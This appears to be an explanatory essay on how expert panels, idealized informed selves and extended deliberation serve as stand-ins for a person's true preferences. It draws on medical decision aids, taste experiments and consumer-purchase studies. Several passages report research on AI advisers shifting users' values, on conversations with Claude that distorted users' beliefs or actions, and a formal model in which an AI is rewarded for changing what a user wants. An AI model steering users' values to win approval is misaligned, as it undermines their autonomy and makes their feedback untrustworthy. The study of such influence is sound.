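# Expert panels and idealized deliberation as stand-ins for a person's true values

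## What it means to check a person's preferences against a standard

People often change their minds about what they want after taking advice, learning new facts or thinking for longer. It is hard to tell whether such a change was an improvement, because there is no answer key for what a person ought to want. Researchers in medicine, philosophy and artificial intelligence have therefore looked for substitutes. Some ask a group of experts which option is best. Others try to work out what the person would choose with full information and no errors of reasoning, or after a very long period of reflection. Each serves as a reference standard, meaning the answer against which someone scores a measurement or a judgment. Machine-learning researchers often call it ground truth. A proxy standard is a reference standard that stands in for a real answer nobody can observe.

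Ana, an invented patient, is 61 and has a cancer that doctors can slow but not cure. Her oncologist offers her two treatments. One gives patients like her about three more years of life, with nausea and heavy fatigue for much of that time. The other gives about two years, with far milder side effects. Ana leans towards the longer life. That evening she discusses the decision for an hour with an AI system that its makers offer as a reflection aid, a tool for helping people work out what they want or value. It makes no recommendation, but asks her what an ordinary good day looks like and what she would miss most. By the end Ana prefers the milder treatment and feels clearer than she has in weeks. It is still hard to say whether the conversation helped her.

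### Preferences, values and considered preferences

A preference is a comparison from someone's point of view, as when Ana prefers the milder treatment to the stronger one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), this point of view distinguishes a preference from a matter of fact and from the impersonal claim that one option is better than the other.

Values are broader than preferences. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) treats them as goals that hold across situations and whose importance is relative. Ana may care about both seeing her grandchildren grow and looking after herself, and her choice of treatment depends on which she ranks higher. A person's underlying ranking usually changes over years, but the priorities active during a single judgment depend on the context. Designers of medical decision aids use the word "values"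 more narrowly. The IPDAS Collaboration's *IPDAS Voting Document* (2005), part of an international effort to set quality standards for such aids, treats a patient's values as the features of the options that matter most to her. In this sense, "avoiding fatigue matters more to me than an extra year" is a value, and it is very close to the decision.

A considered preference is one that a person, say Ana, holds after informing herself and thinking it over. Murray (1998), in *Unconsidered preferences*, posed a dilemma for moral theories that rely on such preferences. If someone else decides how much consideration is enough, the resulting preference may have no authority for Ana. If Ana decides, her considered preference is whatever she prefers at the moment, and the word "considered" adds nothing. Ana might avoid both problems by committing today to a procedure, such as sleeping on the decision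 and talking to two former patients, without knowing which preference it will produce. But she would still have to accept the result, and Murray could reply that her acceptance is just another present preference.

Ana may also have had no settled preference to begin with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap in a person's preferences. In the first, the person only lacks knowledge or reflection, and there is one ranking for her to discover. In the second, she could fill the gap in several ways, and nothing about her determines which. In the third, she cannot fill it at all, because she has no common basis for comparing the options. A proxy standard that gives one right answer for Ana fits only the first case. If she could reasonably have gone either way, the hour with the AI system may have created her preference instead of revealing it.

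### Why a preference is harder to check than a diagnosis

Medicine has a well-developed way of scoring a judgment. *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) defines a clinical reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has a condition. A gold standard would be a reference standard free of error. Researchers run a new test and the reference standard on the same patients and measure how often they agree, reporting the share of sick patients who test positive (sensitivity) and the share of healthy ones who test negative (specificity). Most reference standards have some error, so a diagnosis too can rest on an imperfect stand-in, but whether a patient has a tumour doesn't depend on what anyone thinks.

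Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012), in *Stop the silent misdiagnosis*, compare two imaginary patients. Linda, a healthy woman of 58, has surgery for breast cancer because someone mixed up her biopsy results. When the pathologist finds no cancer in the tissue, the hospital opens an inquiry and Linda considers suing. Susan is 78 and has both heart failure and breast cancer. Her mastectomy goes to plan. Later, a friend with the same disease tells her that she chose hormone therapy instead, expecting to die of something else before the cancer troubled her. Susan realises that she would have made the same choice if she had thought about it. Both women had surgery they did not need, but nobody investigates or even notices the mistake in Susan's case, which Mulley and his co-authors call a preference misdiagnosis.

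Susan's regret is much weaker evidence of an error than the pathologist's report was in Linda's case. It depended on which friend she happened to meet. If she had met a friend who had refused surgery and was now dying of cancer, she might have felt relieved instead. Susan also never lives through the treatment she turned down, so she is comparing a life she knows with one she imagines. Her regret is another evaluation, made later, and it needs checking as much as her original consent did.

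Evaluators of AI systems have often scored value-laden judgments as if each had one correct answer. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers that tested the moral competence of language models and found that 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, ranging from crowd workers' answers to experts' answers. They object that reasonable people disagree on most moral problems above a certain complexity, and that different methods of combining people's answers into one "truth" give different results. Except in extreme cases, they would rather ask whether a verdict falls within an acceptable range, whether good reasons support it and whether the model treats similar cases alike. Appealing to Ana's own values raises a similar problem, even though her choice is personal rather than moral, because Ana before the conversation disagrees with Ana after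 it.

### Three substitutes and three answers

One way to check a preference is to ask an expert panel, a group of specialists who say which option, response or preference is best. Suppose five oncologists review Ana's records and four recommend the stronger treatment. They have watched hundreds of patients go through it, and they know that people of her age usually cope better than they fear. By this standard, the conversation led her to the wrong preference. But the oncologists' votes reflect both what they know about the treatments and how highly they themselves rank survival.

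Another option is to imagine better judgment than anyone actually has. An ideal judge is an imagined or carefully selected person whose knowledge, experience and impartiality are supposed to give the verdict authority. The fully informed self is Ana as she would be with every relevant fact vividly in mind and no errors of reasoning. Philosophers disagree about which of these improvements to include and why the resulting verdict should bind the actual person. If a fully informed Ana, who grasps what the eighth week of nausea is like and what the extra year would contain, would pick the milder treatment, then the conversation led the actual Ana to the right choice. Nobody can interview the fully informed Ana, so someone has to estimate what she would say. Doctors already attempt something similar when they make what Mulley and his co-authors call a "preference diagnosis", an inference about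 what the patient would choose if she were fully informed.

Extended deliberation keeps the real Ana and gives her much more time. If her illness could wait while she spent months with nurses, former patients, her family and people who argue well for either side, she might end up with a plan she had not thought of on the first evening, such as starting the stronger treatment and switching on an agreed date if she can no longer get through an ordinary day. By this standard, the AI system's mistake was to let her stop after an hour. The result might also have been different if she had met the former patients before her family, a problem known as path dependence.

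So Ana gets three answers, and nobody involved need have made a mistake about medicine.

### Errors of fact and the weighing of outcomes

According to the IPDAS Collaboration, a good decision needs "an expert on the facts", such as a doctor, an expert on which features matter most, such as the patient, and a process that helps them talk to each other. Patient decision aids support that process and do not advise patients to choose one option over another.

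On this division, Ana's reason for switching matters a great deal. If she switched because she believed both treatments give the same number of years, she made a factual error that her oncologist can correct. If she understood the figures and preferred two good years to three hard ones, the oncologist has no comparable correction to offer. Whether experts have any authority over that kind of weighing is disputed.

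Factual errors are common, and correcting them changes what people choose. Mulley and his co-authors cite an American study of patients having an elective procedure to open narrowed heart arteries. Nearly 90% believed that it would lower their risk of a heart attack, despite definitive evidence to the contrary. In a Toronto trial, a decision aid reduced the share of patients with stable angina who preferred surgery from 75% to 58%. Doctors can also be badly wrong about what patients care about. They believed that 71% of breast cancer patients rate keeping their breast as a top priority, but only 7% of patients said so. They believed that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy rate living as long as possible as a top priority, but 59% of patients did. A doctor who asked her own patient might do much better than these guesses about patients in general, but the gaps are strong evidence that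 knowing medicine doesn't mean knowing patients' priorities.

An expert can't always separate facts from weighing, because the wording of the facts can affect how a patient weighs them. The IPDAS document gives the example of a treatment that lowers deaths from 4 in 1,000 patients to 2 in 1,000. A doctor can truthfully say that it halves the chance of dying, or that it prevents 2 deaths for every 1,000 people treated. Patients also react differently to "4 in 1,000 may die" and "996 in 1,000 may live". Ana's adviser could therefore sway her decision without saying anything false. Showing patients both versions, as the document suggests, reduces the problem, but someone still has to decide which facts to mention.

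In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction for conversations with AI systems and add another kind of failure. They describe a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might leave the person with the false belief that the forest is scrubland. It might instead leave their factual beliefs unchanged but pressure them, without their noticing, into ranking economic needs above the forest. Or it might change neither their beliefs nor their values, but draft a public comment that fails to express them. For Ana, the equivalent of that last failure would be a message to her oncologist asking for a treatment she does not want.

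### When the adviser has shaped the values

One way to check Ana's choice without an outside judge is to ask whether it fits her own values. Trials of patient decision aids routinely do this. *Are We Improving?* (2021), a review of how such trials measure their results, defines decision quality as the extent to which a patient's choice is informed and consistent with her values. An advantage of this approach is that the patient remains the expert on what matters to her.

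Checking a person's choice against the values they report works poorly when the adviser may have changed those values. Suppose Ana is choosing between medical treatments, and an AI system's questions lead her to rank comfort above extra years of life. She will choose the milder treatment and report values that match it. Her choice and values would match just as well if the questions had pushed her the other way.

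A milder form of this problem appears in the medical literature. The meta-analysis *Clarifying Values* (2021) found that patients' choices match their values better when they do exercises to spell out what matters to them. Methods that draw on multicriteria decision analysis, which compares options on several attributes at once, looked especially good. But those methods show patients how each option lines up with the values they have stated, which is similar to how the exercises' success is measured. According to the review, part of the gain may come from this similarity.

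There is experimental evidence that even a neutral-seeming AI adviser can shift people's values. Rahman and colleagues asked 200 US adults to write advice for strangers facing real dilemmas. Three quarters of them first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed not to recommend an action or advocate any value. The rest read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. On a questionnaire immediately afterwards, those who had talked with a model gave more weight to personal goals, relative to social ones, than those who had read the summary. The difference was small to medium, at 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, and had almost disappeared by the next task. Participants' opinions of the AI system did not predict how much their values had shifted.

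These were other people's dilemmas, and the data don't show whether the shift made anyone's judgment worse. If Ana signs the consent form that evening, she may act on priorities that would have changed back by morning. Asking her again a week later would reveal such a passing influence, but not one that lasted the whole week.

Ana's feeling of clarity doesn't settle much either. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. Those users may have wanted to hand decisions over, and the study mostly measured potential harm rather than actual harm. But some users later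 regretted sending messages the AI system had written, and one said "it wasn't me".

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalise the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They write a person's state of mind as θ and the score the person would give each step of an interaction in that state as R<sub>θ</sub>. The total score depends on which θ the evaluator uses. In one of their examples, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories and would score the first exposure at −100. The exposure makes him a believer, and he then scores each further exposure at +100. An AI system that maximises the scores Bob gives at the time loses 100 points once, gains 100 at every later step, and is ahead from the third step on. If the evaluator uses only Bob's final state of mind, even the initial loss disappears, so the AI system has an incentive to influence him and no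 penalty for doing so.

Scoring by the person's original values also has a drawback, because it can lock those values in. A therapy chatbot scored this way could go on encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that a patient endorsed on the first day. Any change of heart would count against Ana's adviser, even one that freed her from a fear she was glad to lose. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such scoring rules and found that every one either risked rewarding undesirable influence or was impractically cautious. One of their own proposals accepts an influence only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would rate the outcome at least as good as the outcome without the AI system. When those ratings conflict sharply, as Ana's do, doing nothing can be the only acceptable option.

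They also point out that the same numbers can describe very different cases. If the example involved something a person is reluctant to try and later values, instead of conspiracy theories, the influence may look welcome. A complete record of what Ana wanted before and after the conversation would therefore not show whether it helped her. Someone has to decide whose evaluation counts, and choosing among the oncologists, a fully informed Ana and an Ana with months to think is itself a value judgment.

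## Experts as judges of what other people should like

The most direct way to use experts as a standard is to find out what they like and count every departure from it as a mistake. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, did this in two experiments on whether people's preferences get worse when they try to explain them. Explaining moved students' preferences away from expert opinion, but whether the preferences also got worse depends on how much authority experts have over other people's tastes.

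### Strawberry jams and college courses

In 1985 *Consumer Reports* ranked 45 strawberry jams by the average scores of seven trained tasters, who rated each jam on 16 characteristics, such as sweetness and aroma. For their experiment, Wilson and Schooler bought the jams ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th, according to Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel's guide to running it, *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*.

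Forty-nine students tasted the jams. One group then wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking each jam. The experimenter told them that the list was only meant to organise their thoughts, and later threw it away. The control group wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. All the students then rated each jam anonymously from 1 to 9 for a second experimenter, who did not know which group they were in.

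The researchers then calculated the correlation between each student's ratings and the experts' ranking. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means exact reversal. The average correlation was 0.55 in the control group and 0.11 among the students who had written down reasons, and the second figure was too low to distinguish from zero.

When a student ranks five jams without ties, her correlation with the experts is 1 − D/20, where D is the sum of the squared differences between her ranks and theirs. Suppose she agrees with the experts except that she swaps their first and third jams. Two jams are each two places out, so D is 4 + 4 = 8 and the correlation is 0.6. If she swaps their first and fourth jams instead, D is 9 + 9 = 18 and the correlation is 0.1. This change in one student's ranking shifts her correlation by about as much as the gap between the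 two groups. An average over about 25 students is much steadier, but it doesn't show whether most of them agreed weakly with the experts, or some agreed strongly and others had the order backwards.

In the second experiment, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Some analysed the reasons for their feelings about the courses, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than the control group's. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons can draw attention to poor criteria, while rating many attributes can make the options look more alike than they are.

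A later paper, *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993), explains that the "expert" opinion on courses came from student evaluations, not from specialists in education. Students who have taken a course know how it went, and they are in much the same position as the person choosing. The jam tasters had training but nothing in particular in common with the students. But students who evaluated a course had usually chosen it, so they may have had interests that the next student lacks.

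### From disagreement to error

To conclude that introspection made the students' preferences worse, one needs an argument like this:

1. The experts can tell which jams or courses are better.
2. What is better by the experts' standards is also better for the students.
3. So a student whose preferences move away from the experts' now has worse preferences.

The argument could fail because the tasters are unreliable, or because they reliably detect something that students have no reason to care about. And even if experts and students usually enjoy the same things, a particular student might get closer to what she enjoys by moving away from the experts.

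### Whether experts can detect quality

The students in the control group had no training, yet their ratings correlated with the jam tasters' ranking at 0.55. The tasters must have been responding at least partly to something that ordinary people also notice, and not just to the conventions of their trade.

Wine competitions can test judges' consistency by serving them the same wine more than once. In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition*, Robert Hodgson (2008) analysed the scores of 65 to 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges tasted 30 wines at a time, including some poured three times from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine anything from a bronze to a gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than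 about wines they liked, so their low scores may be more trustworthy than their high ones.

Inconsistency of this kind limits how well anyone can agree with an expert. Suppose a judge's scores from two tastings of the same wines correlate at 0.5. Even if a drinker perceived the wines' quality perfectly, their scores would be expected to correlate with the judge's at no more than about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. Averaging the scores of seven such judges raises this limit to about 0.94 if their errors are independent. This is a good reason to trust the jam panel's average more than any one taster. But averaging does not remove a prejudice that the whole panel shares, such as a learned dislike of very sweet jam.

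Consistency does not prove that a judge is responding to anything important. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009), in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, imagine someone who judges apartments only by the number of electrical sockets in the kitchen. If she counts correctly, she will reach the same verdict on an apartment every time, but her verdict will be useless to almost everyone else.

It is also odd to use the jam tasters to show that analysis spoils judgment, because they had themselves scored 16 characteristics one by one. Their training may explain the difference between them and the students. In the MIT Press Reader article *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks suggest that experts have a vocabulary for subtle differences in taste. A student who has no words for what she liked may write about chunkiness or tartness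 because those are easy to describe.

Studies of questions with known answers make this explanation more plausible. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, describe an experiment by Mamede and colleagues (2010) in which doctors diagnosed complex cases. Experienced doctors were 50% more accurate when they worked through a structured procedure than when they answered immediately, but novices were less accurate. Halberstadt and Levine (1999) found that people who thought about their reasons were worse at predicting the winners of college basketball games than people who relied on their gut feelings. So explaining a judgment can make it less accurate, at least for some people and some tasks. Applying this explanation to the jam study also requires assuming that the students' judgments could be accurate or inaccurate.

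### Whether experts' quality is good for everyone else

Wilson and his co-authors raised this doubt about their own work in 1993. They asked what harm there is in a student preferring a different brand of jam from the one experts prefer. They thought that if someone is happy with a choice, nobody has grounds to criticise it.

In *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?*, Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues (2008) analysed more than 6,000 blind tastings, in which people did not know the wines' prices. On average, people enjoyed the more expensive wines slightly less, though there were signs that those with wine training enjoyed them more than cheaper ones. Price is only a rough guide to what experts admire, but the researchers concluded that both prices and expert recommendations may be poor guides for ordinary drinkers.

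These results don't show why trained drinkers differ. Training may help people perceive qualities that were already in the wine, as David Hume thought practice did for good critics. It may also teach people to enjoy what other trained people enjoy. Or people who already like expensive wine may be more likely to take a course. The explanation makes little difference to an untrained drinker choosing a bottle for tonight, because she has no reason to expect more pleasure from the expensive one. The experts' preference would matter more to her if she were deciding whether to take a wine course, because she might come to share it.

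Experts are easier to defend as judges of jam than of wine. The control group's correlation shows that trained and untrained tastes overlapped considerably for these five jams. But Wilson and Schooler chose jams from near the top, middle and bottom of the ranking, and people who agree that the 1st jam beats the 44th may not agree about the 11th and the 14th. The tasters also scored only sensory characteristics, so a student who wants a cheap jam, or one with less sugar, could reasonably rank the five differently.

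### Students' own reasons and their later satisfaction

One of Newell and Shanks's two objections to the usual reading of the jam study is that the students' ratings closely matched the reasons they had written. Someone who wrote that she loved a jam's fruitiness went on to rate that jam highly. The students therefore seem to have known the immediate basis of their ratings, even though it differed from the experts'. Newell and Shanks admit that the match may be partly artificial, since students who expected the experimenter to check for consistency might have adjusted their ratings to fit their reasons.

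This objection shows how much the assessment of these students depends on the standard used. Trials of medical decision aids check only whether a person's choice fits the values she reports. The students would score well on that check, though the same ratings score poorly against the expert standard. But the match between their ratings and their reasons doesn't show that their preferences improved, because Wilson and Schooler claimed that writing the reasons had changed the preferences.

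The other objection concerns timing. Most students in the reasons group tasted all five jams before they explained their feelings about any of them. They had to remember how the first jam tasted after four others, which may have pushed them towards features that were easy to recall. The control group also waited before rating, but its members did not have to reconstruct each taste to write about it. In an early version of the experiment, five participants gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam, and they agreed more closely with the experts. Newell and Shanks acknowledge that five people are far too few to settle the matter. But the damage may have come from explaining a fading memory, in which case giving reasons straight after each taste might do no harm.

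Wilson and his co-authors looked for a standard that did not depend on experts. They asked 43 female students to rate five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as one of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half of the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. Everyone then chose one to take home while the experimenter was out of the room. Of the 21 students who had not written down reasons, 20 took one of the paintings, compared with 14 of the 22 who had.

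A researcher reached 40 of the students by phone an average of 25 days later. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. The students who had analysed their reasons were about half a standard deviation less satisfied than the others. The researchers' explanation is that the good points of a funny poster are easy to put into words, so students talked themselves into liking it, and their usual taste returned once the poster was on their wall.

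This is better evidence of a mistake than the correlation with the jam tasters, because the people judging the choice were the ones living with it. But part of the result doesn't fit the explanation. Students who analysed their reasons and still took a painting were less satisfied than control students who took one, at −0.10 against 0.23 on the researchers' standardised scale. If analysing reasons lowered satisfaction by leading students to the wrong poster, these students should have been as satisfied as the controls. The groups are too small to say whether the difference is real. Only six of the students the researcher reached in the reasons group had taken a humorous poster.

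The effect also seemed to depend on knowledge. Among students who had taken few art courses, those who analysed their reasons were much less satisfied, while among students who had taken more, there was little difference. Wilson and his co-authors add that, in earlier studies, people who concentrated on their feelings without explaining them did not change their attitudes in the same way. Ana's AI system, which asked what an ordinary good day looks like, may therefore have been safer than one that asked her to justify her choice. That is a guess, because it applies findings about posters to cancer treatment, and Ana cannot try one treatment for a month and then swap it for another.

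### Cars and other people's weights

In experiments on choosing a car, researchers went further and set the right answer themselves. The best known are by the Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues (2006), who tested whether people choose better between complex options if they stop thinking about them. Participants saw about 40 facts about four imaginary cars, one at a time and in random order. Some then thought carefully for a few minutes without seeing the facts again. Others solved anagrams, so that any further thinking about the cars had to be unconscious. Of those who solved anagrams, 60% chose the best car, compared with 25% of those who thought carefully, the rate guessing would produce.

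The "best" car was the one with the most good features, and every feature counted equally, so cup holders mattered as much as fuel economy. Suppose one car has eight good features out of ten, lacking only a low price and good fuel economy, and another has six, including those two. With equal weights, the first car wins by 8 to 6. A driver who thinks that price and fuel economy each matter three times as much as any other feature would score the first car 8 and the second 3 + 3 + 4 = 10. If she picks the second car, the experimenter marks her choice wrong, even though it fits her priorities better.

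Newell and colleagues (2009) therefore asked participants how important each feature was to them and worked out the best option for each person. Whether people had deliberated, been distracted or chosen immediately, most of them picked the option that scored best on their own weights. By this standard, the advantage of not thinking disappeared. But participants gave their weights after choosing, so some may have decided that cup holders were important because they had just picked the car with cup holders.

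Usher and colleagues (2011) avoided this problem by asking participants for their weights first. Software then built each person a set of options in which one was best by that person's own ratings. Almost 70% of the distracted participants chose it, compared with fewer than 30% of those who thought carefully. Taken at face value, this is stronger evidence against deliberation than anything in the jam study, because people who thought hard did badly by their own standards. But the participants were again working from memory. In a study by Payne and colleagues (2008), people who could deliberate for as long as they liked did as well as distracted people, and both did better than people who had to keep thinking for a fixed time. When Usher and colleagues presented the information in smaller portions, with time to think after each, they still found a small advantage for distraction. Newell and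 Shanks concede that poor memory alone does not easily explain this result.

The advantage has not held up well in other laboratories. In *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious?* (2009), Calvillo and Penaloza report several experiments in which distraction did not improve decisions. Some included a dominant option, meaning one at least as good as the others in every respect. This removes the problem of weights, because nobody who cares about the listed features has a reason to choose anything else.

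Dijksterhuis and his colleagues replied that Newell and Shanks had picked their studies selectively, and pointed to a meta-analysis by Strick and colleagues (2011) that identified conditions under which distraction helps. In *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, Shanks and Newell cited an experiment in which Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012) set up those conditions as favourably as they could and found no benefit. A later Dutch experiment with almost 400 participants varied the distraction task, the time allowed and the complexity of the decision, among other things. About 60% of participants chose the "best" option however they had been told to think. An accompanying meta-analysis found that the evidence for unconscious thought came mostly from small studies.

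This is good evidence that distraction does not generally help people choose, but it doesn't show that the researchers defined the best car correctly. The 40% or so who chose another car might have misremembered the facts, or they might have chosen well given how much each feature mattered to them, which nobody asked.

### Follow-ups to the jam study

Several researchers tested the idea behind the jam study with different objects or a different standard. In *Thinking too much or too little?*, Tordesillas and Chaiken (1999) studied the choice of college courses again with a modified procedure. They point out that there are different kinds of introspection, and that people can think carefully about a decision without listing reasons for it.

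Nordgren and Dijksterhuis took four paintings from the Museum of Modern Art in New York and four from the Museum of Bad Art in Boston, and treated the museums' choices as the measure of quality. Seventy-three students rated the paintings, either after trying to think hard about their reasons or from a first impression. They preferred the modern art by only about 2.5 points on a 50-point scale. Students who deliberated were no better or worse at telling the two collections apart than those who gave first impressions. The experiment was much like the first one and also used an expert standard, but it did not reproduce the loss of agreement with experts.

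The students who deliberated did change their ratings slightly more when they saw the same paintings 50 minutes later. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis found the same with jelly bean flavours, which are closer to jam. People who deliberated about the jelly beans were less consistent than either people who relied on first impressions or people who received no instructions. However, "deliberation" in the painting experiment meant looking at each picture for about four seconds instead of a little over two. Neither this nor a few minutes of writing about jam is much like the months of reflection Ana might want.

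None of these experiments repeats the original tasting, so they can't show whether the figures of 0.55 and 0.11 would replicate. The guide by Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel presents the original results without a new test. The original tasting used 49 students and five jams, so the gap between the groups could easily be larger or smaller in another sample.

### When expert taste is evidence about a layperson's good

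Experts' preferences can still be useful evidence about what someone else would enjoy, but anyone relying on them should first check that the experts give similar verdicts when they judge the same thing twice. Hodgson's method of serving judges three glasses from one bottle is a simple way to check, and organisers could do the same with essays, paintings or medical case notes.

Researchers then have to show that laypeople's reactions follow the experts' ranking when the options are about as similar as the ones the person faces. A correlation across jams ranging from the best to the worst is little help to a shopper choosing between two good ones. The laypeople should also react without knowing what the experts said, because a gold medal on a wine's label can change how much they expect to like it.

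The experts must also be judging for the same purpose as the person they stand in for. A panel that scores aroma and texture can help someone who wants a pleasant breakfast, but not someone who is mainly trying to eat less sugar. If the person has clear priorities, the experts can score each feature and let her decide how much each one matters. This would have been a fairer way to decide which car was best.

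Even when all this holds, the ranking is only a starting estimate for any one person. If Ana's neighbour has never tried any of the five jams, the experts' favourite is a sensible first purchase. If she has eaten two of them for years and prefers the one ranked 32nd, her own experience is much better evidence of what she likes. To outweigh it, the experts would need to point to something she has missed. They might tell her that the jar she tried had gone off, which she could check by opening another.

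Ana's five oncologists meet some of these conditions. They could assess the same anonymised case twice and can compare their forecasts of nausea and fatigue with what patients later report. It is much harder to check their judgment that the extra year is worth it. Former patients' satisfaction has the same weakness as Susan's regret, and those who died early cannot answer. Ana therefore learns more from the four-to-one vote about what to expect from the treatments than about which to choose.

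## What informed people choose for themselves

Ana's oncologists were judging somebody else's choice. Researchers can also study informed choosers, people with expert knowledge who are buying something for their own use. If pharmacists hardly ever buy a famous brand of aspirin, for example, other shoppers might stop buying it if they knew as much. A pharmacist buying aspirin has more at stake than a trained taster scoring jam, but she is buying for her own headaches and on her own budget, so her choice is a guide for other people only if they want roughly what she wants.

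### Pharmacists and headache remedies

In 2013 the American pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 Bayer aspirin tablets for $6.29 and 100 tablets of its own brand for $1.99. The two products had the same active ingredient, dose and directions. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) investigated whether people who pay the higher price are making a mistake.

The researchers used records of more than 77 million shopping trips by about 125,000 American households, whose members scanned the barcodes of everything they bought between 2004 and 2011. Surveys asked household members about their occupations and tested whether they knew the active ingredients of five well-known headache remedies. The average respondent got 59% right, while pharmacists got 89%. The researchers compared national brands with store brands that had the same ingredient, form and strength. They counted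 a purchase only if shoppers had bought both versions from the same chain in the same quarter.

Store brands made up 74% of the pills that the average household bought and 91% of those that pharmacists bought. Income and location could explain some of this gap, but pharmacists and physicians were still 15 percentage points more likely to choose the store brand than other households with similar incomes and demographics that shopped in the same chain, area and quarter.

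A simple model shows when buying the national brand is a mistake. Let p be its extra price, v the extra value the shopper thinks it has, and v* the extra value she would think it has with a pharmacist's knowledge. She buys it if v is at least p. If v* is less than p, buying it is a mistake, and she loses p − v*. Suppose she thinks Bayer's tablets are safer and so worth $5 more, but would put the difference at $1 with a pharmacist's knowledge. At the CVS prices, she pays an extra $4.30 for something worth $1 to her, so she loses $3.30.

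Nobody can observe shoppers' true preferences (v*), so "Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?" infers them from what informed shoppers buy. It estimates that if everyone were as well informed as a pharmacist or physician, and prices stayed the same, consumers would gain the equivalent of 4% of all spending on headache remedies.

### Why pharmacists might be a fair comparison

The inference depends on informed and uninformed shoppers having the same underlying tastes once researchers control for the differences they can measure. Bayer could still be better, or its familiar box comforting, as long as pharmacists value these benefits as much as other shoppers do.

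Bronnenberg and his co-authors offer three pieces of evidence for the assumption. Health workers and other shoppers made similar choices between features such as tablets and caplets, which suggests that their other tastes in painkillers are alike too. Staff discounts and free samples don't seem to explain the result, because pharmacists and physicians who were not currently working still bought more store brands. Pharmacists also don't seem to be thriftier in general, since they were no more likely than others to buy store-brand salt, sugar or baking soda.

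Chefs fit this account less well. They bought more store-brand salt and sugar than other people, as you would expect of food experts, but they were also 11 percentage points more likely to buy store-brand headache remedies. The researchers suggest that some of their knowledge may carry over from one kind of product to another, but chefs may also just care less about brands.

The most direct test compared experts with other well-informed shoppers. Among people who identified all five ingredients and fully agreed that store brands are just as safe, the gap between pharmacists or physicians and everyone else fell from 15 points to 3, too small to distinguish from zero. If pharmacists simply had different tastes, the gap should have remained. However, "just as safe" is close to being a reason to buy the store brand, so people who already preferred it may have been more willing to agree. Matching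 shoppers on that belief may therefore have removed some differences in taste as well as knowledge.

They also argue that any remaining difference in taste would make their estimate too low. Doctors probably care at least as much as other people about the quality of their medicine, so they should buy more national brands if those brands were better, but they buy fewer.

Copying the pharmacist would make a shopper worse off in one situation. If believing in Bayer makes its tablets relieve her headache better, her belief gives her a real benefit, which she would lose if she learned what the pharmacist knows. Bronnenberg and his co-authors acknowledge that their method can't handle this case and that brands are known to affect how well painkillers work.

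The method does not always favour the cheaper product. Chefs bought store brands for 77% of their salt, sugar and baking soda, compared with 60% for the average household. But across 241 categories of food and drink, being a chef made people more likely to buy the store brand in 148 and less likely in 93, and most of the differences were too small to distinguish from zero. Even experts were willing to pay for national brands of most foods. This makes the aspirin result more trustworthy, because the method could have shown that national-brand aspirin was worth the extra money.

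### Sugary drinks and the nutritionist's shopping basket

It is harder to say what counts as a mistake when people differ in how much they enjoy the product. Economists have increasingly argued for taxing some goods because of the harm that buyers do to themselves through inattention, mistaken beliefs or lapses of self-control, according to Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2023), in *Sin Taxes*. To set such a tax, a government needs to know how much of people's consumption is a mistake. The same three economists had estimated this for sugary drinks in *Regressive Sin Taxes* (2019), using purchase records like those in the aspirin study and a survey of the households that supplied them. Their method has four steps:

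1. Measure each shopper's nutrition knowledge with a questionnaire, and their self-control by asking whether they have sugary drinks more often than they should.
2. Estimate how purchases vary with knowledge and self-control among households that are otherwise similar, including in how much they say they like these drinks and care about their health.
3. Predict what each household would buy with the knowledge of a dietitian or nutritionist and no self-control problems.
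4. Subtract this prediction from what the household actually buys, and treat the difference as its error.

By this method, the average American household would buy 31 to 37% fewer sugary drinks if it had expert knowledge and perfect self-control. The economists calculated that the best nationwide tax would be 1 to 2.1 cents per ounce. In a companion overview, Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky note that American cities that tax sugary drinks most often charge one cent per ounce, and conclude that the best national rate may be higher.

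Nutritionists supply only part of this standard. For self-control, the method relies on each person's own view of how much they should drink. A man who says he drinks too much cola may regret every can, or he may enjoy it and be repeating what his doctor told him. The estimate counts his answer as a sign of a mistake in either case.

Suppose a household buys 10 litres of sugary drinks a month, while nutritionists with the same income, family size and age buy 7. The estimated error is 3 litres, which can also be expressed as a price. If every extra 10 cents per litre would cut the household's purchases by half a litre, it would take an extra 60 cents per litre to bring them down to the nutritionists' level.

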